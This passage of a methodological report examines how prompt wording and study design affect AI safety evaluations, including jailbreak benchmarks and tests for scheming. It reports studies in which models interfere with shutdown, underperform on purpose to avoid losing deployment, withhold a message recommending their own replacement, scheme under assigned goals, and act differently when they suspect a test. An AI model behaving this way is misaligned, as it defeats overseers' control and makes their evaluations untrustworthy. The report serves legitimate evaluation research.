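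That conclusion is too strong, at least for o3. Lengthening the document and making the warning less prominent could weaken a real incentive to score badly as well as clear up a misunderstanding. A researcher who had worked on earlier sandbagging tests of o3 also produced results from versions without the misleading sentence. In many of these, o3 still did worse when a high score meant losing deployment or knowledge, but its scores did not drop significantly under other stated consequences. Confusion about what the user wanted does not, on its own, easily explain why the type of consequence would matter so much. One of the researchers behind the reanalysis accepted that the wording about o3 had been an oversight, but still thought confusion could explain o3's behavior in their own scenario.

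### Changing one feature at a time

If a rewritten scenario changes several things at once, we can't tell which of them affected the result. According to *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a single scenario can't show whether a model resists shutdown because it tends to preserve itself or because a sufficiently well-crafted prompt can manipulate a model into almost anything. Adding and removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed helps to distinguish these explanations.

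Their study, from UK AISI, is partly a response to the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues that research on scheming lacks control conditions. It collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments, each of which gave the model a chance to do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can leave out a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. A program set 12 features of each scenario at random, independently of one another, and the researchers fitted this model:

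log-odds of misbehavior = baseline + effect of feature 1 + … + effect of feature 12

Six of the features are strategic, in that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
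- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include instructions about how to behave, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels that mark where the model should write its reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of features by how much each improved the model's fit to the data. If strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the other features alone by 50, and all 12 together by 110, the strategic share is (60 − 50 + 110) ÷ (2 × 110), or about 55%. In the real data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

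The results for individual features are easier to interpret. The labels and dates, which come closest to pure changes of wording, had very small effects. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with people, and telling it not to do anything people would disapprove of. This last instruction is general and worked fairly consistently across environments, which gives some support to the researcher in the shutdown exchange. But most of the misbehavior in the study was mild, and a large change in the odds is still far from full obedience.

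Whether the misbehavior would achieve its purpose had little effect on how often models misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence against the idea that models carefully weigh consequences, though they note that the scenarios made this feature less obvious than the conflicts and threats. A large strategic effect also did not always indicate a bad motive. Recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had requested almost only when their goals conflicted with people's, but the transcripts showed them asking the user for clarification instead.

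As in most studies of rare misbehavior, the researchers' first scenarios produced almost none, so they kept revising them until some appeared. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time whether or not it is threatened. A researcher writes 20 versions of a threatening scenario, runs each 20 times, and keeps the version with the most misbehavior. That version will show a rate of about 16% on average. When the researcher removes the threat, misbehavior returns to 5%, so the threat appears to have tripled the rate.

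Rerunning the chosen version would correct this error only if its high rate was due to chance. Some wordings may really produce misbehavior when combined with a threat, and the effect would then be real for those wordings but absent from most others. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, to avoid tuning the scenarios to one condition. They acknowledge that the scenarios are still unusually likely to produce misbehavior and may not represent ordinary use.

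In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied fewer features across many more scenarios. They used language models to write 400 scenarios in which an agent performs an ordinary technical task, then added or removed a long-term goal, pressure to succeed, hints about strategy, and monitoring. Without any of these features, the five models they tested schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures.

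The goal took a different form in each story, so its effect can't depend on the phrasing of one sentence, as the apparent effect of a user's distress did in Aamir and Bin Adil's first experiment. It is less clear what the effect means, because the system prompt assigns the goal (for example, making sure that a company keeps using the agent), so a model that pursues it is partly following instructions.

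The 22% to 32% rate without any added goal is more worrying but also less reliable. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint, so the average excludes scenarios where none of them did.

The judge is another weak point. Measured against human labels, its accuracy was 83.03%, its precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) was 83.03%, and its recall (the share of scheming runs that it flagged) was 100%. These figures are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, including the 17% that people considered harmless. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize a harmless run, and an unknown share of the baseline may be false alarms.

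### Did the new wording change whether the model suspected a test?

A rewording can also change a model's behavior by changing its evaluation awareness, meaning whether it interprets the prompt as a test. This could make behavior better or worse. A model that interprets the prompt as a likely safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, while one that interprets it as a game may treat sabotage as the intended solution.

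Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown experiment included many suspicions of the second kind. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With advance notice, far fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of them included this suspicion. The clarified instructions may therefore have worked by ruling out a hidden puzzle as well as by settling which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind gives no matching figures for compliant runs, so it is unclear whether the suspicion caused the resistance or was common in all the runs.

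Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) summarize the evidence in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little causal effect on their benchmark performance. Aranguri and Bloom found that saying so raised the refusal rate of one open model, Kimi K2.5, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made covert misbehavior less common. These results may all be correct, since they concern different models and behaviors.

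The usual precaution is to look for runs in which the model mentions a test and exclude them or compare them with the rest. But Heidari and colleagues found that what models write is a poor guide to what they represent internally. They used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, their method at its best picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. A judge saw signs of test awareness in only 0.2% to 6.1% of the models' replies, and those signs were almost uncorrelated with the internal measure.

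The internal measure may partly detect differences in format or subject, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from ordinary chats. The judge's figures also depend heavily on the scoring scale. For the trained versions of two Olmo models, the same judge found signs of awareness in 2.5% to 6.1% of replies when it scored them from 0 to 3, but gave 57% to 67% of them a score above zero on a scale from 0 to 100. A researcher who excluded flagged runs could therefore discard a small share of all runs or most of them.

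For the same reason, it is only slightly reassuring that Ruan and colleagues saw no evidence of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of the models they tested.

Evaluation awareness can also distort experiments that change one feature at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 models were more likely to mention being tested when their goal conflicted with what people wanted, though the conflict at most doubled the odds. If suspecting a test makes a model behave better, the experiment will understate how much the conflict would increase misbehavior in real use. Even the label for the model's reasoning may be a cue that it is being tested. One label common in published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable group of models, and the researchers suspect that those models had learned to associate it with testing.

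To learn whether awareness of being tested explains a particular change in behavior, a researcher would have to measure that awareness under both wordings, or change it while keeping the wording fixed. Heidari and colleagues took a step toward the second method. They made some models more likely to write about being tested by altering the models' internal activity in the direction associated with tests, but they didn't check whether this changed any misbehavior.

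### When is it right to blame the experiment?

Suppose Model B's ten wordings were versions of a sabotage scenario, and the model sabotaged half its runs on one version and none on the others. A researcher studying refusals would report a weak point with a 50% failure rate, while a critic of scheming research would point out that the behavior was absent from the other nine versions.

Part of the difference is reasonable because the two fields usually make different claims. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever caused the model to provide them. A sabotage result matters mostly for what it suggests about other situations, and if a small clarification eliminates the behavior, there is less reason to expect it elsewhere. As Hubinger argued, controls matter more for claims about propensity than for reports of a failure in safety training.

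The fields also differ in who chooses the wording. People who want harmful information will look for a phrasing that works. Operators rarely look for a prompt that makes their own agent disobey them, but they can write one by accident. Suppose that one task in 10,000 includes a shutdown and leaves its priority unclear, and that a model interferes with the shutdown in 15% of those cases. A service that runs a million tasks a day would then have about 15 incidents a day. Interference caused by ambiguous instructions is still a safety problem if such instructions are common, so their frequency in real use matters more than whether the model had a survival drive.

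It also matters what the clarification changed. If the behavior disappears when a misleading sentence is removed, that is good evidence that the sentence caused it. If it stops because the new prompt forbids it, the result shows that the model obeys the prohibition but reveals little about what the model would do without one. The Google DeepMind instruction falls between these cases, since it resolved a real ambiguity by telling the model which action to take. The control in which the shutdown came after the problems is better evidence, because it removed the conflict without adding a prohibition. It counts strongly against a general drive to avoid shutdown, but it can't rule out the critic's narrower worry, because a model that has finished its task no longer has a task-related reason to resist.

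A critic who tries 20 clarifications until one removes the sabotage has the same selection problem as a researcher who tries 20 scenarios until one produces it. Google DeepMind reduced this risk by testing its instructions on two models it hadn't written them for. A member of Palisade's team has said that the original finding came from roughly the second setup they tried, so it doesn't appear to have come from a long search.

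Misalignment may even take the form of sensitivity to the prompt. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity* (2025), Wyse, Stone and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code readily gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked them to be evil, and often gave fewer when it asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Comparison models without that training mostly didn't respond this way. Dismissing the bad answers because a different prompt removes them would be a mistake in this case, since the training had changed how the models responded to such prompts.

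Blaming the experiment is therefore most justified when the claim is about a general motive, the clarification removes a confusion without forbidding the act, and people are unlikely to write the original prompt in practice. The highest rate of interference that Palisade reported, 97% of trials, fits these conditions poorly because the task was ordinary arithmetic and the models had been explicitly told not to interfere.

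## How the choice changes experimental design and reporting

A researcher has to decide which quantity to estimate before choosing prompts, because one test can produce very different statistics. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test in which Tech against Terrorism, a London organization, gave 134 models 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. All but two of the models gave some useful information, but users who said they were terrorists got a usable reply just under 2% of the time.

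Both figures can be accurate. The first counts every model that failed at least once in the test, so it is close to a worst case, while the second is an average. A model with a 0.5% chance of failing on each request would still have a 96% chance of failing at least once in 627 requests.

The table matches five kinds of claim with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Wordings needed | Controls | Statistics to report |
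|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users get a refusal about 95% of the time | A random sample from real traffic or a defined population, with few runs of each | Several judges, and human checks on some of the replies | The average, an interval that includes wording variance, and the spread across wordings |
| No wording makes the model fail more than 5% of the time | The worst wordings that a search can find | The same search on every model, then fresh runs of the worst wordings | The failure rate in the fresh runs, an upper quantile, and the method and size of the search |
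| The refusal is shallow | Pairs that differ in one feature but make the same clearly harmful or clearly harmless request | Reruns of the original, the same edits on a question unrelated to safety, and an edit that should change the answer | Flips in excess of those on the reruns and the unrelated question, with an interval |
| The model misbehaves because of a motive | Many scenarios, each with and without the motive | Everything else in the scenario stays the same | The difference within each scenario, and how much it varies between scenarios |
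| The model sometimes breaks a rule | One can be enough | Repeat runs, and a person who reads the transcript | The exact prompt, the number of failures and runs, and how the researcher found it |

### Sampling for an average

An evaluator who has user logs should sample messages at random without removing duplicates first. If half of all users type the same sentence, it should make up about half the sample, but with duplicates removed it would count only once. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so the evaluator will probably have to filter the logs by topic before sampling. A filter that matches only blunt phrasings can bias the result, because it leaves out indirect ones, on which the model may behave differently.

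Without logs, the evaluator has to define a population, such as all the paraphrases a particular model would write for a particular set of requests, and limit the claim to that population.

The variance formula favors many wordings with few runs of each, though at least some wordings need two or more runs to separate wording variance from sampling variance. Evaluators can also compare designs before running them. Messing plotted the projected standard error of the AILuminate safety benchmark against its cost for 360 possible designs. The plan should also cover the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* recommends publishing the judge's instructions and considering the use of several versions.

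Some evaluators don't have the resources for a large sample. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) suggest a narrower claim for organizations such as a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between two models and has no safety benchmark in its language. Their "claim contract" fixes the scenarios, the scoring rules, the judge, the model that plays the user, the settings and the number of reruns. The agency can then say which model did better under those conditions, but not that either model is safe in general. If it changes any of these components, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

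Gautam and colleagues recommend ten reruns. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The second figure makes nine runs look more reliable than they are, because those nine were among the ten used to calculate the ten-run score. The test also had only eight scenarios, and rerunning them can't show how a model would do on others.

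### Searching for a worst case

The worst wording a researcher finds sets only a lower limit on the true worst-case rate, because a longer search might find a worse one. Researchers should therefore report the size of the search along with the result.

One way to report this sensitivity is as the cost of finding a successful attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announces a ranking by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models and estimated the cost of finding one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost was under $60 for the weakest model. The search found no such attack for the two strongest, so FAR.AI could report only that the cost exceeded $14,200. This lower bound is a better way to report a failed search than a success rate of 0%, which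 would suggest that no attack exists.

The results also show how much a success rate depends on the search method. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. On the weakest model, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) met the standard. The published totals imply that 385 of the expert-guided attacks (77%) did. Readers can compare either percentage with another study's only if the report describes the search.

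The number of attempts causes the same difficulty. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan measures how often a model follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads "within 15 attacks". The best model failed 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3%. If every attack had the same chance of success, those rates would be about 0.16% and 17% per attack.

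The highest failure rate in a sample of wordings tends to rise as the sample grows. An estimate of a quantile, such as the 95th percentile (the rate that only the worst 5% of wordings exceed), stays roughly the same and becomes more precise. A random sample needs 59 wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%, and 299 to have the same chance of including one of the worst 1%. But a quantile needs a defined population, just as an average does, and it is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who looks for wordings that nobody would type by chance.

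### Isolating a cause

Claims about shallow alignment or motives depend on comparing responses to the original and edited prompts, so the researcher should run both sets in random order over the same period. A company can update a model or its filters at any time. If all the original prompts run on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, a change caused by an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of wording.

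The controls require many more runs. A study with 100 requests, an original and an edited wording of each, and ten runs per wording takes 2,000 runs. Asking an unrelated control question about the same wordings adds 2,000, and including a third version of each request with a relevant change adds 1,000.

Varying several features at once can give more precise estimates from the same number of runs, as long as the researcher sets each feature at random and independently of the others. Suppose a study tests 12 features with 2,600 runs. If it changes one feature at a time, it can use 200 runs for the baseline and 200 for each edited version, so each estimate compares 200 runs with 200. If it sets all 12 at random on every run, each estimate compares about 1,300 runs with 1,300, and the standard error falls by about 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method in their study of misbehavior.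 But each estimate is an average over the settings of the other features. If a threat matters only when the model also has a goal, the researcher has to test for that interaction separately.

### Two honest reports on the same data

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 wordings at random, and ten of them happen to be weak for Model B. The evaluator runs every wording 200 times on both models. The first 100 runs serve to identify the worst wording, and the other 100 to measure its failure rate. Typical results would be:

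| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, with 95% interval | 95% ± 0.3 points | 95% ± 3 points |
| Wordings with a true failure rate above 20% | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Failure rate on the worst wording, in the runs that identified it | About 11% | About 58% |
| Failure rate on that wording in the other runs, with 95% interval | 5% (2–11%) | 50% (40–60%) |

A report on average use would give both models a refusal rate of about 95% on such requests, with a less certain estimate for Model B. A report on the worst case would give the failure rate under the worst wording found in a search of 100, which is about 5% for Model A and about 50% for Model B. Both reports are honest, but the first is more useful to a company predicting how many harmful replies it will have to deal with, and the second to one that expects users to share wordings that make the model fail.

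It would be misleading to present the 95% as a guarantee against a determined user, or to compare Model B's worst wording with Model A's average.

The worst-case figures don't necessarily make Model A the better choice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter about draft US guidance, distinguishes between an AI agent that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. It argues that developers can fix the first with targeted changes, while the second is too unpredictable to deploy reliably. By that reasoning, Model B might be preferable, since its developer could find the weak wordings and train the model on them. The argument is convincing for accidents but weaker for misuse, because attackers can also find the weak wordings, and may do so first.

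### What averages conceal

Averaging can hide a weak point, and it can also reverse how two models rank on their worst wordings. Suppose a third model, Model C, refuses 93% of the time on every wording. Model B has a higher average, 95%, but refuses only 50% of the time on its worst wording.

Cisco, which sells security products, found such a reversal in 15 commercial models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest failure rates on single messages, in the low single digits, but failed 11% to 16% of the time when attackers could continue the conversation and adapt. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, at about 8%. The attackers added context and adopted personas, so they changed more than the wording. Still,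 the result shows that the model with the best average on fixed prompts may not be the one that best withstands a persistent attacker.

Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a program that split questions into parts made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points. These effects average to a decrease of only 1 point.

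An average can also hide severe failures. Gautam and colleagues score each scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and rescale the mean to a range of 0 to 100. A model that gets 3 in every scenario scores 75, and so does one that gets 4 in three-quarters of them and 0 in the rest. They therefore report the share of zeros separately. In their comparison of two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

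### What searches inflate

Searching for the worst wording inflates the measured failure rate of the wording it selects. A researcher who published the 11% from the search for Model A's worst wording, instead of the 5% from the fresh runs, would report a weakness that doesn't exist.

Comparisons between kinds of rewording have the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests 26 kinds, from typos to changes of tone, and none has any effect. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one kind will appear to matter. An article that reported only that kind would look like good evidence of an effect. The usual correction is to lower the accepted chance of a false positive in each test, in this case from 5% to about 0.2%.

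### Limiting the researcher's choices

Pre-registration makes it harder to choose a result after seeing the data. For a study of rewording, the plan should specify the wordings, the judge, the rules for excluding replies and the main statistic. In a worst-case search, researchers can't list the prompts in advance because each one depends on the results of the last, but they can still register the search method, the budget, the stopping rule and the number of fresh runs for the final measurement.

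Pre-registration didn't prevent a mistake in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, but it put the change on the record. One of the paper's four registered benchmarks was meant to measure sycophancy, but Gringras, who wrote the paper, later realized that its questions tested factual recall. Gringras had to register a replacement benchmark in an addendum, and the original questions became a control unrelated to safety.

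To support a claim that rewording makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test can't support that claim, because a small study may have missed the effect. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, the two wordings count as equivalent at the usual 5% error rate.

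Gringras used a margin of 2 points in either direction. Two of the three scaffolds reduced safety scores by 0.8 points on average. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero and within the margin, so they were probably real but too small to matter by Gringras's standard.

Showing that two wordings produce equivalent behavior takes a lot of data. If a model refuses 95% of the time on both wordings, an evaluator needs about 2,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the refusal rates differ by less than 2 points. The acceptable margin also has to depend on how serious the harm is. Two points may be negligible for needless refusals, but the same margin would allow replies that help with a weapon to rise from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase.

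Researchers can also report the result under every reasonable analysis, a method called a specification curve. Gringras listed 29 choices that could have affected the findings. The main curve varied three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers), giving 18 analyses. A broader exploratory curve varied nine, giving 384 analyses.

A study of rewording might use three judges, two rules for counting partial compliance, two rules for unreadable replies and two sets of paraphrases, one limited to paraphrases that people judged equivalent. Combining these choices in every way gives 24 analyses. If 23 of them show a wording effect, readers can be fairly confident that it doesn't depend on the scoring. If only the strictest judge finds one, the effect may come from that judge. Jordan's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely with the counting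 rule, so a single analysis may not be enough. Running many analyses can't correct an error they all share, such as using paraphrases that changed the request.

### What developers and independent testers publish

Composite indices are at one extreme of current practice, since they reduce many results to a single number. On December 1, 2026, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

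The score therefore penalizes a model that refuses everything. But if the index were a weighted average that counted refusals twice as much as compliance, a model with a 97% refusal rate and an 85% compliance rate would score 93. A model with a 91% refusal rate and a 97% compliance rate would also score 93, although it would answer three times as many harmful requests. You also can't tell from the composite alone how much of a model's shortfall comes from adversarial prompts. Artificial Analysis does chart refusal rates separately.

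The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its harmful requests should therefore be far from any sensible threshold for refusal, which makes flips easier to interpret.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, the source of one of the five evaluations, reports the two kinds of error separately. It pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, ranks models by the risk in their replies and lists the over-refusal score beside it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, provides some statistical support for keeping such results separate. It analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found three distinct factors, including strictness of refusal and truthfulness, so a model can score high on one and low on another. The wide uncertainty in Gringras's reliability coefficient is another reason not to rely on a composite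 score.

For AILuminate, MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. A draft extension, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, also compares each model's ordinary grade with its grade when the prompts include attacks. Under attack, 35 of 39 models got lower grades, and safety scores fell by an average of 19.81%. The draft doesn't name the models, so a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

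MLCommons also publishes the judge's error rates, a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. Few of the other publishers' headline figures come with such rates. If these are the shares of harmful and harmless replies, respectively, that the judge misclassified, and if the rates were the same with and without attacks, the measured effect of the attacks on the rate of harmful replies would be about 53% of the true effect.

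Developers' system cards are somewhere in between, since the Anthropic and OpenAI cards described earlier give results under more than one condition. Anthropic's audit for misbehavior ran roughly two sessions per scenario description, which is close to the best design according to the variance formula, except that the descriptions are not a random sample of real use.

| Publisher | Headline statistic | What the published results compare |
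|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | One weighted score | Models |
| MLCommons | A grade | Types of hazard, and prompts with and without attacks |
| Anthropic | Harmless response rate | Replies with and without the consumer instructions |
| OpenAI | Safe completion rate | One attempt and several attempts |
| Tech against Terrorism | Number of models that gave useful information | The user's stated purpose |
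| Cisco | Attack success rate | Single messages and conversations |
| FAR.AI | Cost of the first broadly effective attack | Random and expert-guided searches |
| Gray Swan | Failure rate within 15 attacks | Models |

None of these figures measures how much results vary across equivalent wordings of the same request, a statistic that comes mainly from academic studies. For example, Zhou and colleagues report how many requests were safe in their original wording but unsafe in at least one other, and Klerings and colleagues report failure rates for each grammatical form.

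In a comparison by Tech against Terrorism, users who said they were safety researchers got usable replies 16.9% of the time, nearly nine times as often as self-declared terrorists. The organization's founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model with this pattern has not become safe and has only "been made polite". A stated purpose gives the model new information, so a difference in replies is not a defect in itself. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the higher figure is more relevant to misuse.

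Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* proposes that developers publish failure rates for single messages and conversations side by side, break them down by the attacker's strategy, and manually review any model with a gap of more than 15 points between the two rates. More than half of the models Cisco tested had a gap of at least 15 points. Cisco also found that switching on reasoning in one of xAI's Grok models cut its failure rate in conversations by more than 40 points. No public benchmark or model card Cisco had reviewed reported variation of this kind.

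Many developers publish little about safety of any sort. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but that responsible AI benchmarking, though increasing, isn't keeping up with the technology.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers the measurement-error view better than the view that wording sensitivity is a finding. In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31. The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and acknowledges that changes to a prompt's format can introduce random or systematic variation that an analysis may not account for. It also lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

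The Princeton researchers thought the draft was too weak on both counts. They asked NIST to recommend that evaluators run each task several times, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and report how performance changes. They also wanted reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average. Their evidence came from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, in which reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

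In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start and, if they revise their prompts along the way, to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would let readers see how hard someone had searched for a striking wording. Under the network's advice, scoring should always be the same for every model, but the choice of prompts should depend on the goal. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompts to each one.

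However, the network's advice is mainly about capabilities. It excludes refusal tests and propensity evaluations, where the two views of wording sensitivity differ most.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers propensities. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and it commits those that sign to evaluations with "internal validity", "external validity" and reproducibility. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists ways to show internal validity, including large samples, tests of statistical significance, and rerunning an evaluation under different conditions with individual parts changed, such as the strength of the prompts. These are examples rather than separate requirements, so a company could meet the standard without rewording any prompts.

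The code's requirements are firmer for worst cases. Signatories commit to testing their safeguards under adversarial pressure and to drawing out the model's abilities and tendencies as skillfully as the people who might realistically misuse it. This indicates how much effort a worst-case search should involve, but the code doesn't set a number of attempts or require companies to publish a failure rate for each wording.
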